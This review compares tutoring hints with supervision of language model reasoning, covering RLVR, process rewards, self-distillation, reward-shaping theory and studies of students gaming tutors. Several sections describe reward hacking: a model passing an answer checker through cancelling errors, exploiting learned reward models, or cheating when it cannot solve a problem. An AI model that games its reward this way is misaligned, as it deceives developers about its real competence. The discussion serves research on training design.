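# Process-guiding hints and answer-revealing corrections in the supervision of AI models

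## What hints, corrections and rewards tell a learner

A learner who gets stuck on a problem can receive two kinds of help. A process-guiding hint directs the learner's reasoning without stating the scored result. An answer-revealing correction states that result, alone or at the end of a worked solution. Designers of tutoring software, a field that began in the late 1960s, have long had to choose between the two. Developers of large language models now face the same choice. When a model repeatedly fails a mathematics or programming problem in training, they can add a hint, correct a step or supply the solution. For students and models alike, help is worth giving only if it improves how the learner later performs unaided. Help can also backfire if the learner finds a way to get the score without doing the work.

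A small algebra problem helps to keep the kinds of help apart. A learner has to solve 3(x − 4) = 18. On line 2 the learner writes 3x − 4 = 18, having multiplied the x by 3 but not the 4. Everything after that is sound: 3x = 22, so x = 22/3, or about 7.33. The correct line 2 is 3x − 12 = 18, which leads to 3x = 30 and x = 10. A teacher who sees this work could respond in at least five ways:

- "The final answer is wrong."
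- "Line 2 is wrong."
- "The 3 multiplies everything in the bracket."
- "Write 3x − 12 = 18."
- "x = 10."

### How a step-based tutoring system works

*The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) describes tutoring software as two nested loops. The outer loop selects a task, such as an equation to solve. The inner loop runs once for every step, which is an action on the screen that advances the solution, such as typing 3x − 4 = 18. After a step the system gives feedback, in the simplest case only "right" or "wrong", and it gives a hint when the student asks. Simpler homework programs have no inner loop and mark only the final answer.

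Andes is a step-based physics tutor that students at the United States Naval Academy used for homework. *The Andes Physics Tutoring System* (VanLehn, Lynch and colleagues, 2005) explains that each entry turns green if it is correct and red if it is wrong, as soon as the student makes it. In an algebra tutor of the same design, the learner in the example would see line 2 turn red before reaching 3x = 22. The student can then ask what is wrong with the red entry, or what to do next, and Andes usually responds with a hint sequence, a short series of hints for one step that runs from general to specific.

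When a student uses a cosine where the force calls for a sine, the first hint in Andes is "Check your trigonometry." If the student clicks "Explain more", Andes displays a general formula for the component of a vector along an axis. Another click displays the bottom-out hint, the last in the sequence, which gives the exact correction to enter: "Replace cos(20 deg) with sin(20 deg)." The Geometry Cognitive Tutor, a program for school geometry, has the same structure, except that each step consists of filling in one text field (Shih, Koedinger and Scheines, 2008). Sale and Muldner's *Learning with an algebra computer tutor* reproduces one of its hint sequences. The first hint is a question about the radius of circle A, the second is a question about how to work it out from the diameter, the third is the rule that a radius is half a diameter, and the bottom-out hint is the answer, 46.5.

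A hint can address the mistake a student has made or the step to take next. VanLehn sketches six hints for a student who turns 2 + 3x = 20 into 5x = 20. Three address the mistake by asking whether adding 2 and 3 was appropriate, then asking whether the implied grouping is legal, and then stating the rule that multiplication takes precedence. The other three address the next step and end by telling the student to enter 3x = 20 − 2. A system that can only detect a wrong line can't give the hints about the mistake, because it can't diagnose the error.

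Hint sequences start with the vaguest hint so that the student does most of the thinking. VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, a review for a meeting about teaching robots and software agents, reports a similar approach among human tutors, who give prompts before difficult steps, mark attempts, offer hints to students who struggle, and withdraw this support as competence grows. Human tutors decide when to give a stronger hint, but most software leaves that decision to the student. Some students click straight through to the bottom-out hint and copy it, which is one form of gaming the system.

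### How a language model learns to reason

On a reasoning problem, a language model usually writes out its working, which researchers call the chain of thought, before its answer. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, including both the working and the answer. The most common way to improve such a model is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) gives the usual rule, which is a reward of 1 if the model's final answer equals the stored correct answer and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more likely and low-reward rollouts less likely. GRPO, the most common algorithm, scores each rollout against the others for the same problem.

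DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report that did most to establish the method, describes training the model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model put its working and its answer between separate markers, but not on the content of the working. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

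If a model made the mistake in the algebra example, its rollout would continue to x = 22/3 and earn 0. The update would make every line less probable, including 3x = 22, which follows correctly from the line before. After a successful rollout, the update makes every line more probable, whether or not it was useful. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) treat this as the central weakness of rewards for final answers. They call the task of working out which step deserves the blame "credit assignment". When every rollout for a problem fails, there is no better attempt to reinforce, and the model learns nothing from the problem. They found that at the start of training on one set of olympiad-level problems, every rollout failed in more than 80% of the groups of rollouts.

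A student who is told an answer is wrong can think about why, but a model in ordinary RLVR never receives its reward as input. The reward is a number that goes to the training algorithm and affects the model only through the update. A hint is text in the model's prompt, so the model can use it within the same attempt. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in between, in which the model is given a written critique of its first attempt and tries again.

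### The five responses in model training

A reward of 0 from the answer checker means that the final answer is wrong. This is outcome supervision, training feedback that judges only the final result. Song and colleagues describe such a reward as a single bit of information per rollout, or attempt. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* points out that this amount does not grow with the length of the attempt, so a model learns no more from one verdict after writing ten thousand words of working than after writing three lines.

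"Line 2 is wrong" corresponds to process supervision, which OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) defines as rewarding each correct step of reasoning. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the process reward for an attempt is the sum of the scores of its T steps, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. The scores can come from people or from a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps. Even in the algebra example, someone has to decide what counts as a correct step. The line 3x = 22 follows validly from a false line, so a scorer that checks whether each step follows from the previous one will rate it differently from a scorer that checks whether the step leads towards the solution.

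The counterpart of "the 3 multiplies everything in the bracket" in AI training is a hint in the prompt. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) prints the instructions used to produce such hints. They tell a strong model to distil the one critical insight behind a problem without solving it, and the training software then places that insight before the question. *Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a hint sequence very close to a tutor's. A knowledge hint names a concept or formula, a planning hint outlines a strategy, and a solution hint gives a concrete calculation. In the example, these might be "use the distributive law", "expand the bracket, then isolate x" and "3 × 4 = 12". The software tries the most abstract hint first and stops as soon as the model solves the problem, so the model cannot click ahead to a more specific hint as a student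 can.

The correction "Write 3x − 12 = 18" works almost exactly like the method of Yang and colleagues. Their model compares its own failed attempt with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step, replaces only that step and continues from there. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) also reveals steps, but from the start of the solution. If every unaided rollout for a problem fails, the model receives the opening of a reference solution on the next pass through the data. This replaces the learner's own approach, which a correction would have kept up to the error.

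"x = 10" corresponds to putting the reference answer in the prompt, or to supervised fine-tuning on complete worked solutions, in which the model learns to reproduce a text that already contains the answer. Such a text carries far more information than a one-bit reward. Song and colleagues place full demonstrations and one-bit rewards at opposite ends of the scale, and add that full demonstrations are expensive to collect.

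Several of these methods use the solution without showing it to the learner while it is solving the problem. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had another model write their hints from the correct solution steps. Information that is available during training but not when the model is in use is called privileged information. One family of methods, on-policy self-distillation, trains a model on its own rollouts to match a copy of itself that is given such information.

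### Judging and revealing

Hints, corrections and rewards differ in what they evaluate (the result, a step, or nothing) and in what they reveal about the solution (nothing, a direction, the next step, or the answer). Discussions of supervision often don't separate the two.

| Response | Judges | Reveals | Counterpart in model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The final answer is wrong" | the result | nothing | an outcome reward of 0 |
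| "Line 2 is wrong" | a step | nothing | a low process reward for that line |
| "The 3 multiplies everything in the bracket" | nothing | a direction | a conceptual hint in the prompt |
| "Write 3x − 12 = 18" | nothing | the next step | a one-step correction, or the opening of a reference solution |
| "x = 10" | nothing | the answer | the reference answer in the prompt, or a worked solution to imitate |

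The last three responses imply that something went wrong when they follow a mistake, but a teacher could also give any of them before the learner has written anything. VanLehn mentions an experimental tutor that reminds students of the chain rule before a tricky step in calculus, when there is nothing yet to judge.

An outcome reward depends on the correct answer, since the checking program needs x = 10 for the comparison, but the model receives only the verdict. The most common confusion is to take "outcome supervision" to mean "giving the outcome". In process supervision, a low score for line 2 locates the error, but the learner still has to work out how to fix it. A related mistake is to assume that process supervision shows the learner how to proceed. Yang and colleagues count the lack of such guidance as an obstacle in its own right, because penalising a bad step does not ensure that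 a better one will replace it.

The two questions are separate, so a training method can combine any answer to one with any answer to the other. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) pairs abstract hints about the process with a reward for the final answer alone. According to its ethics statement, this means that nothing directly supervises the intermediate reasoning, so it may still contain fabrications. Zhang and colleagues use the same pairing.

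A single verdict of right or wrong doesn't reveal the answer, but a long series of verdicts can. VanLehn notes that students can guess steps rapidly until the system marks one correct. Guessing takes far fewer tries when each step gets its own verdict. Suppose a solution has three lines and each line has ten plausible versions. A student who gets a verdict only on the whole solution may need up to 1,000 tries, while one who gets a verdict on every line needs at most 30. Such guessing defeats the purpose of a tutoring system, but reinforcement learning works by trying many times and keeping what scores well. Whether it produces competence depends on how hard it is to score well without being competent.

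### What counts as the answer

Both definitions at the head of this section refer to the scored result, which differs between systems. Andes scores steps and gives little weight to final answers, because with so much help available nearly every student gets them right. According to VanLehn and colleagues, its score measures the proportion of entries the student made correctly, with some credit for good habits such as writing out the fundamental principles. The system deducts points only for bottom-out hints, since a penalty on every hint would discourage students from asking.

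In a tutor like that, "write 3x − 12 = 18" is an answer-revealing correction because it gives the student the step they were about to earn credit for, even though x = 10 is still two lines away. In RLVR, where only x = 10 earns a reward, the same sentence is a process-guiding hint because it doesn't state the scored result. Yang and colleagues apply this distinction by keeping corrections that supply a step and discarding the few that contain the final answer, so that the model cannot simply memorise it. Findings about bottom-out hints in schools therefore shouldn't be applied directly to one-step corrections in model training, since the closer counterpart of a bottom-out hint, for a model whose reward depends on the final answer, is that answer.

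How much a revealed step gives away also depends on how much work remains after it. Once a learner sees 3x − 12 = 18, solving for x is routine. Yang and colleagues correct rollouts that can run to hundreds of steps, and more than 60% of the first errors they located came after step 50, so one corrected step may leave a lot of work or very little.

Whether a step counts as correct depends on the scorer's goals. VanLehn calls a step incorrect if it is inconsistent with the tutor's teaching objectives, and course instructors decide how to treat a valid but roundabout solution. For example, a student who starts on 3(x − 4) = 18 by dividing both sides by 3 gets x − 4 = 6, which is valid algebra. A tutor currently teaching the expansion of brackets might still mark the step incorrect, while a program that checks only for x = 10 would not penalize it.

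### Measuring transfer and reward hacking

Transfer is how well a learner performs on new problems, or without help, after learning with help. A fair test for the learner in the example would be to solve 5(x − 2) = 35 without hints. A learner who has understood the bracket will write 5x − 10 = 35 and reach x = 9. Getting the first problem right by copying "x = 10" doesn't show whether the learner can solve this one.

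Researchers usually measure what students learn from tutoring by testing them before and after it. Sale and Muldner gave 50 undergraduates a paper test in algebra, then up to 40 minutes on 12 problems with a tutoring program, then a second paper test with the same 11 questions but different variable names. They scored both tests out of 40, with a point for each algebraic rule that a solution required, and adjusted the later scores for the earlier ones. A test like this measures what students can do unaided on the kind of problem they have practised, but gives little evidence of whether they would recognise the same structure in a word problem.

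To test a trained model, researchers run it on problems that were not in the training set, without the help it had in training. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, report results on seven mathematics benchmarks. The score is often pass@1, the share of problems the model solves in a single attempt, or more generally pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts. Song and colleagues define the task so that the model gets written feedback in training but not afterwards, and therefore has to internalise it.

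A model can succeed while help is still present without having learned anything. Yang and colleagues took 334 problems that their model had failed in all of 128 attempts. When the model continued from its own wrong step, 0.07% of the continuations reached the right answer, compared with 1.56% when it continued from the corrected step. This large relative gain, from a very low base, shows that the corrections were good. It is not evidence of learning, because the model had not yet been trained on them. The evidence of transfer came after the model had trained on such corrections and then gone through ordinary reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, was then nearly 14% above that of the original model.

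Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend, without doing the task. Suppose a model solving 3(x − 4) = 18 writes 3x − 4 = 18, then 3x = 30, then x = 10. The second mistake cancels the first, and a checker that looks only at the answer gives full reward. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this outcome reward hacking. The term seems too strong for a single lucky rollout, but it fits better once training has reinforced the faulty route often enough for the model to take it regularly.

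Judging steps does not remove the problem, because a process reward model is also trained and makes mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) states that an outcome reward is hard to hack as long as the checker is trustworthy, whereas a learned scorer of steps can be biased or badly calibrated, and a model under training may exploit that. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps, after seeing them hacked in large-scale training. For general conversation, they had no program that could check answers, so they used a learned model of human preferences, but only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 training steps, because they had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

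To detect any of this, an experimenter needs a second measure that is not part of the reward, and has to look for cases where the reward rises but the second measure does not. For this reason, Ye and colleagues report the quality of the intermediate reasoning separately from the accuracy of final answers. An ordinary test without hints is usually enough to detect a student who has gamed a tutoring system, because the student has no steps to copy. A model is harder to catch this way because most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, as the training reward did. A model can therefore do well on new problems, and appear to show transfer, with reasoning that a reader would find faulty.

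## What theory predicts about revealing answers and judging steps

### The assistance dilemma

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who develop tutoring software at Carnegie Mellon University, called the choice between giving and withholding help the "assistance dilemma". Help saves time and spares students failures that teach them little. But a student who sees the next step no longer has to work it out, and working it out may be how the student learns.

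The dilemma predicts an inverted U. As help increases, learning should first rise and then fall, so the best amount should lie somewhere between no help and complete help. Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, express this as the learning that a student gets per unit of cost:

L = [P·S_b + (1 − P)·F_b] / [P·S_c + (1 − P)·F_c]

P is the probability that the student succeeds. S_b and F_b are the learning benefits of a success and a failure, and S_c and F_c are their costs, mainly in time. More help raises P but usually lowers S_b, because an assisted success demands less thought. The invented numbers below show how the curve arises, assuming that a failure has a benefit of 1 and takes three minutes, and a success takes one minute.

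| Help | P | S_b | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | 10 | 1.08 |
| a hint | 0.7 | 7 | 3.25 |
| the answer, which the student copies | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| the answer, which the student studies | 1 | 4 | 4.00 |

The first three rows form the inverted U. The last row breaks it, because a student who treats the revealed answer as a worked example may learn more per minute than one who gets a hint. The dilemma is therefore no basis for ranking hints above answers until someone has measured the benefits, which depend on what the student already knows and does with the help. Pavlik and Koedinger had a working model for spacing practice sessions and had made partial progress on the mix of examples and problems. For most other kinds of help, the formula was still a hypothesis. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* likewise treats the long dispute between direct instruction and discovery learning as a matter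 of fitting parameters for a given goal and state of knowledge.

The formula also applies to RLVR, except that F_b is 0 when every rollout for a problem fails. In that case, any help that produces an occasional success is worth considering, but the formula doesn't predict which kind would leave the model with the largest improvement after the help is removed.

### Privileged information and the imitation gap

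A teacher can also use the answer without showing it to the learner. Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist published a theory of this in 2009, called "learning using privileged information". An ordinary supervised learner gets pairs (x, y), such as a biopsy image and a diagnosis, while their learner gets triples (x, x*, y), where x* is privileged information such as a pathologist's written description of the image.

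Their method uses x* to estimate how difficult each training example is, which keeps the learner from distorting its rule to fit misleading cases. In the ideal case, a teacher supplies those difficulties exactly, and the bound on the learner's excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Ignoring constants, 100 examples could then give the same bound as 10,000 without the teacher. With real privileged information, the gain depends on the assumption that a fairly simple rule can predict an example's difficulty from x*.

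In that theory, the hidden information affects how the learner treats an example, but the learner still has to predict the target y from x. Problems arise when the teacher uses hidden information to choose the actions that the student is supposed to copy. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap. They prove that a student that imitates such a teacher learns the average of the teacher's behaviour over the situations that look the same to the student. The proof assumes that the student can represent any behaviour that depends only on what it observes, and that training finds the best imitation.

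Suppose there are four identical-looking keys and one lock, and the right key may be different each time. A teacher who knows the right key picks it at once. The student sees this teacher choose each key in a quarter of the demonstrations and can't tell the cases apart, so it learns to pick at random and succeeds 25% of the time. Another teacher doesn't know the right key and tries the keys in turn. The student can see everything this teacher's choices depend on, so it can copy the procedure exactly and always open the lock, after (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 tries on average. The informed teacher is therefore worse to imitate, even though it is better at opening the lock.

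The 25% figure depends on how the student trains. It holds if the student gets only one try. The informed teacher's demonstrations offer no guidance for a second try because they never include a failed key. If the student instead practises on its own and asks the informed teacher for advice after key 1 has failed, the averaging covers only the other three keys, so the student learns to pick at random among the keys it hasn't tried. This also takes 2.5 tries on average. Practice on the student's own attempts closes the gap here because trying a wrong key does little harm and rules that key out.

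Weihs and colleagues give an example in which imitating a better-informed teacher leads an agent to a worse choice. The agent faces four doors. The first opens with a fixed code and gives 1 point. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2, and their positions change every time. The teacher knows where the 2-point door is and always opens it. The imitator doesn't know, so it picks one of the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, although it could have earned 1 point by learning the code. Reinforcement learning after the imitation would have to undo the habit of picking among the three doors and then find the code by chance, which is practically impossible if the code is long.

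In another example from Weihs and colleagues, the agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a goal out of sight at one end. The teacher can see the goal and walks straight to it, so the imitator learns to step left or right with equal probability until an end comes into view. If an end becomes visible nine steps from the start, this random walk takes 81 steps on average to reach that point, while walking in one direction takes nine. When they trained agents on a two-dimensional version, students learned better policies from teachers whose field of view was closest to their own. They propose that the student imitate the teacher only where it could in principle reproduce the teacher's choice, and learn from reward everywhere else.

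Unlike in the keys example, the answer to a mathematics problem contains no information that the question lacks. The equation 3(x − 4) = 18 already determines that x = 10, so a student with unlimited computing power would have no imitation gap. For a real model, the hidden part is whatever it can't yet work out at that point in its reasoning, so the theorem applies only by analogy. The analogy suggests that a hint the model could almost have found itself should leave a smaller gap than an answer it had no way of deriving.

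### How an informed teacher scores each token

On-policy self-distillation applies the same idea to every token, the word or piece of a word that a language model writes in one step. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) traces the method to Vapnik and Vashist and describes how it works. The teacher, the copy of the model that sees a reference solution, computes a probability for every possible next token at each position in the student's rollout, without writing anything itself. Training then raises the student's probability for each token where the teacher's is higher and lowers it where the teacher's is lower.

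Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, isolate the part of this signal that comes from the reference. If T, N and S are the probabilities from the teacher with the reference, the teacher without it, and the student, then

log T − log S = (log T − log N) + (log N − log S)

The first bracket is the effect of the reference. The second is zero at the start of training if the teacher and student run in the same mode, because they are then the same model with the same prompt.

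If the model's predictions with and without the reference are consistent with each other, the first bracket equals the pointwise mutual information between the token v and the reference r, given the problem and the text so far. By Bayes' rule, it can be written in two ways:

log [p(v | r) / p(v)] = log [p(r | v) / p(r)]

The right-hand side measures how much the token raises the probability that r is the solution. A token that the solution entails, such as the "12" in 3x − 12 = 18, gets a positive score. A token that is equally likely with or without the solution gets zero, and one that fits other solutions better gets a negative score.

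A small example shows why this training tends to reduce deliberation. Suppose a problem looks solvable by either method A or method B, but only one works. The student starts with A 40% of the time, with B 40% of the time, and with "let me test both" 20% of the time. A teacher whose reference solution uses A might give these openings 90%, 5% and 5%. The scores, in natural logarithms, are +0.81 for A, −2.08 for B and −1.39 for testing both. On a similar problem whose reference solution uses B, the scores for A and B swap, while testing both still gets −1.39. The original version of the method minimises a divergence whose optimum is the average of the teacher's predictions, so a student that can't tell the two problems apart ends up at 47.5%, 47.5% and 5%. It now commits to one method 95% of the time, much as the imitator in the key example picks a key at random.

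This argument assumes, as an empirical premise, that the informed teacher deliberates less whatever the solution turns out to be. A perfectly consistent reasoner could not do this. By the law of total probability, its informed predictions, averaged over all the solutions it considered possible, would equal its uninformed ones, so "let me test both" would still average 20%. Language models aren't necessarily consistent in this way. A model with the solution in its prompt can write like someone who knows the answer and has no reason to test anything, and Shrestha and Tessier cite work in which such teachers suppressed verification and self-correction.

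The signal can also favour reconsidering a step. After the student has written 3x − 4 = 18, a teacher that has seen 3x − 12 = 18 should assign a high probability to "wait" as the next word. The prediction is therefore strongest for deliberation before a choice, when only the teacher has seen which option is correct.

### The case for supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning, argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) that developers should reward the steps of a system's reasoning rather than optimise it end to end for results. In long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research, results arrive too late to train on or never arrive, but people can still examine the reasoning. They also argued that rewarding steps is safer, because a system optimised for a measured result will exploit any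 difference between the measure and what people wanted, and a more capable system will find more such differences. A system rewarded for steps that people understand and endorse has less to gain from exploiting these differences. Finally, they expected lock-in, since developers who have built their systems around outcomes would find it hard to switch.

Critics object that step rewards limit performance. A step reward reflects what the judge already recognises as good reasoning, so training may never reach methods the judge would reject or fail to understand. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was rewarded only for winning and became superhuman at Go. Rewarding it for moves that human experts approved of might have held it back. The objection is strongest where a program can easily check the result, as in Go or much of mathematics. It is weaker for a forecast about 2050, because there is no result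 yet to optimise for.

The safety argument also requires that the step scores don't come from outcomes. Many process reward models learn to score a step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer, so steps that lead to answers the final checker accepts still score well. MONA, a training method discussed with the experiments on reward hacking, keeps later outcomes out of the step reward for this reason.

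### How much data outcome supervision needs

Another argument for process supervision is efficiency, since outcome rewards carry little information per attempt. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, a learner needs only modestly more data with outcome rewards than with process supervision.

They consider a fixed dataset of N attempts, each H steps long, which some reference policy produced. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Under process supervision the dataset contains the reward for every step, and under outcome supervision it contains only the sum. Their method looks for the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, by least squares, and then uses these estimates as if they were part of the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated value of any policy π differs from its true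 value by at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / N)

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often π takes that action in that state to how often the reference policy does.

Importantly, C compares single actions rather than whole attempts. Suppose an attempt consists of 20 choices between two options, and the reference policy chooses at random. It produces any particular sequence once in 2²⁰ (about a million) attempts. But each option at a given step appears in half of the attempts, so C is 2 if the state records only the step number.

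Totals can expose errors in the estimates for individual steps when attempts with different beginnings pass through the same state and then continue differently. An estimate that overrates an early step and underrates a later one by the same amount gives the right sum for one attempt, but the sums stop matching when these errors are combined with those from other attempts. The proof relies on this recombination, which requires that the state contain everything relevant to what follows.

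That requirement is a problem for language models. The state is normally the whole text so far, so attempts that begin differently never reach the same state later. When discussing token-level preference training, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then essentially becomes the ratio for whole attempts. Outcome supervision is still no harder than process supervision in the theorem's sense, because the guarantees for process supervision depend on the same C. But both guarantees may then require an impossible amount of data.

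The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, so that both kinds of supervision describe the same goal. In RLVR, the only true reward is for the final answer, so the step rewards in the theorem's sense are zero until the last line. A teacher who marks line 2 wrong adds a judgement that the outcome doesn't contain. The theorem is therefore about the amount of data, and doesn't settle what to judge, which is the question Stuhlmüller and Byun raised.

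Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to learners that collect their own data, as models in reinforcement learning do. They assume that a single distribution of data could cover everything the available policies might visit, and that the learner's candidate functions include the true values and rewards. The number of attempts needed is then within a factor of about H of a standard guarantee for step rewards. The learner has to estimate the rewards and plan its exploration together, because a learner that fits the rewards first may get stuck where new data no longer correct its mistakes.

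They also construct problems in which outcome supervision is exponentially worse than step supervision. These problems have only two steps, and the learner knows in advance how actions lead to states, but the reward depends on d unknown parameters. With step rewards, a learner needs on the order of d²/ε² attempts to come within ε of the best policy. With only the total reward, the number of attempts needed to come within even 0.1 grows exponentially in d. Seeing only the total makes the task as hard as a known search problem in which the reward is flat for almost every action and rises only near one unknown direction. So a single reward at the end can be nearly enough if the data cover the relevant states well, but methods that rely on a simple structure in the step rewards may fail when the learner sees only the total.

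### When step rewards preserve the best outcome

Step rewards can also change which behaviour is best. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state exactly when this doesn't happen. Every policy that is optimal for the step rewards is also optimal for the outcome if and only if, at every point in an attempt, each action that allows the highest total of step rewards from there on also allows the best expected outcome.

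A tutor that insists on expanding the bracket, and so rejects x − 4 = 6, satisfies the condition because expanding also leads to x = 10. The student has one fewer method but is just as accurate. Now suppose a scorer gives one point for every valid line, up to ten lines, and the attempt ends when the student states the answer. The student maximizes the step rewards by padding the solution with restatements. On line 10, another restatement and "x = 10" each earn one point, so the student can collect the maximum without answering. The condition fails because of this tie, even though the scorer never marked a line incorrectly.

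The condition describes fully optimal policies. Wu and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee that a finite amount of training will find one.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential-based shaping, a way to add step rewards that always satisfies the condition. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and gives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 1, the extra rewards add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). If every final state has a potential of 0, this sum is the same for all attempts at a problem, so it can't change which attempt is best.

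In the algebra example, the potential might be 0 for the original equation, 0.4 for 3x − 12 = 18, 0.7 for 3x = 30 and 0 once the attempt is over. The student receives +0.4, +0.3 and −0.7, which cancel, plus the usual reward for the answer. Restating a line earns nothing, and undoing a step subtracts exactly the reward that step earned. The guarantee requires the potential to depend only on the state and to have a fixed final value. It doesn't cover which potential would make learning faster.

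The same reasoning explains another result of Jia and colleagues, about step scores derived from outcomes. The value V(s) is the reward that a given policy can expect from state s, and Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect after taking action a there. They prove that the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), can serve as the step reward without changing the optimal policy. When an action always leads to the same next state, as when a model appends a line to its text, the advantage equals the original reward plus shaping with V as the potential. The proof assumes that the learner knows how actions lead to states. If the advantages are estimated, the loss depends on how accurate the estimates are on data that cover every policy.

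Using Q itself as the step reward can fail. Suppose a model can start a problem in two ways. A familiar method works 60% of the time, whatever the model does next. A better method always works if the model takes the right second step, but the model currently takes that step only 10% of the time. Adding up Q over both steps gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for the familiar method and at most 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for the better one. Training on these scores therefore produces a policy that succeeds 60% of the time when 100% was possible. With advantages, the low value of the better method's first step cancels out, so the totals rank the methods by their true results. Jia and colleagues prove that the loss from using Q can be at least a third of the maximum reward, and they criticise its wide use in training language models.

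Potential-based shaping also preserves the flaws of the outcome reward. An attempt that reaches x = 10 through two cancelling mistakes still earns as much as a sound one. Other step rewards can satisfy the ordering condition and still favour the sound attempt, since both attempts get the full outcome reward. But if a model can't solve a problem honestly and can get past the checker by cheating, cheating earns the most outcome reward, so any step reward that makes the honest attempt the better choice violates the ordering condition.

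## Log studies of students who skip to the answer

Under the assistance formula, a revealed answer can be worth less than no help if the student copies it, or more than a hint if the student studies it. Tutoring systems log every entry and hint request with a timestamp, so researchers can look for signs of whether a student copied or studied the answer.

### How students game a tutoring system

Some students click through a hint sequence too quickly to read anything and slow down only at the bottom-out hint, according to LearnLab's *Help abuse*. Others guess systematically. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) gives the examples of entering 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, and of ticking every box in a multiple-choice question until the software accepts an answer. Rushing through hints and guessing systematically both count as gaming the system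 because the student gets through the exercise by exploiting hints and feedback instead of learning the material.

Baker's *Gaming the System* traces the first report of such behaviour to 1973, when students used a computer through a teletype. Before the current term caught on, some researchers and teachers called it "sleazing", a word from a high-school student.

In a 2006 study of one unit of the Geometry Cognitive Tutor, Aleven and colleagues classified 36% of students' actions as help abuse, according to LearnLab. The figure falls to 14% if a run of rapid hint requests counts as one action. If all the abuse came in such runs, they would have averaged about three clicks each. The lower figure better reflects how often students decided to skip ahead, since one decision can produce several clicks.

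### Gaming and test scores in five classrooms

The study that gave the behaviour its current name relied mainly on classroom observers rather than logs. Baker and colleagues followed 70 students aged about 12 to 14, in five classes at two schools in the north-eastern United States, through a two-lesson unit on scatterplots. Two observers each watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, in an order set beforehand, while appearing to look at someone else. They put each observation in one of six categories, such as working on the tutor, chatting about something else or gaming. They made 563 observations, about eight per student. Each student also drew a scatterplot as a test before and after using the tutor, and the average score rose from 40% to 71%.

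Gaming took up only 3% of the students' time, but it predicted their final scores about as well as their prior knowledge did. The correlation with the post-test was −0.38 for gaming and 0.32 for the pre-test. After adjustment for the pre-test and general academic achievement, the correlation for gaming was still −0.34. Off-task conversation took up 11% of the time, yet its correlation with the post-test was −0.19 and not statistically significant. Lost time is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the gamers did worse.

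The eight students who gamed most also knew the least to begin with. They averaged 8% before the unit and 44% after it, whereas the 53 students whom the observers never saw gaming went from 49% to 78%. A fairer comparison is with the 24 non-gaming students whose pre-test scores were equally low, who went from 7% to 68%. They finished 24 points above the students who gamed most, which is a large difference, but it could be due to chance because that group had only eight students (p = 0.10).

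These groups rest on very few sightings. Three per cent of 563 observations is about 17, and the observers saw 17 students gaming, so they probably saw most of them do it only once. If a student games 3% of the time, eight observations would miss it almost four times out of five. Random errors like this usually weaken a correlation, so they don't explain the association with low scores. But they make the 17 students, 24% of the total, a poor guide to how many ever game. Logs cover every action and can give a much higher figure. Vanacore et al. (2024) found gaming among 94% of students, as Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) report in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*.

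Baker and colleagues considered two explanations for the gamers' low scores. Gamers may care more about finishing than about learning, in which case they would also learn less when they aren't gaming. Or they may game on the steps they find hardest, so that even a little gaming makes them miss the practice they most need. Boredom fits the data less well, because frequent gamers spent about as much time on other off-task behaviour (15%) as students who never gamed (14%).

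They also warned that making gaming harder could start an arms race. Designers had introduced hint sequences partly because students overused a feature that gave the answer on demand, and students responded by clicking through the sequences to reach the answer. Further obstacles might also hinder the many students who use hints properly.

### What students learn from a hint in Andes

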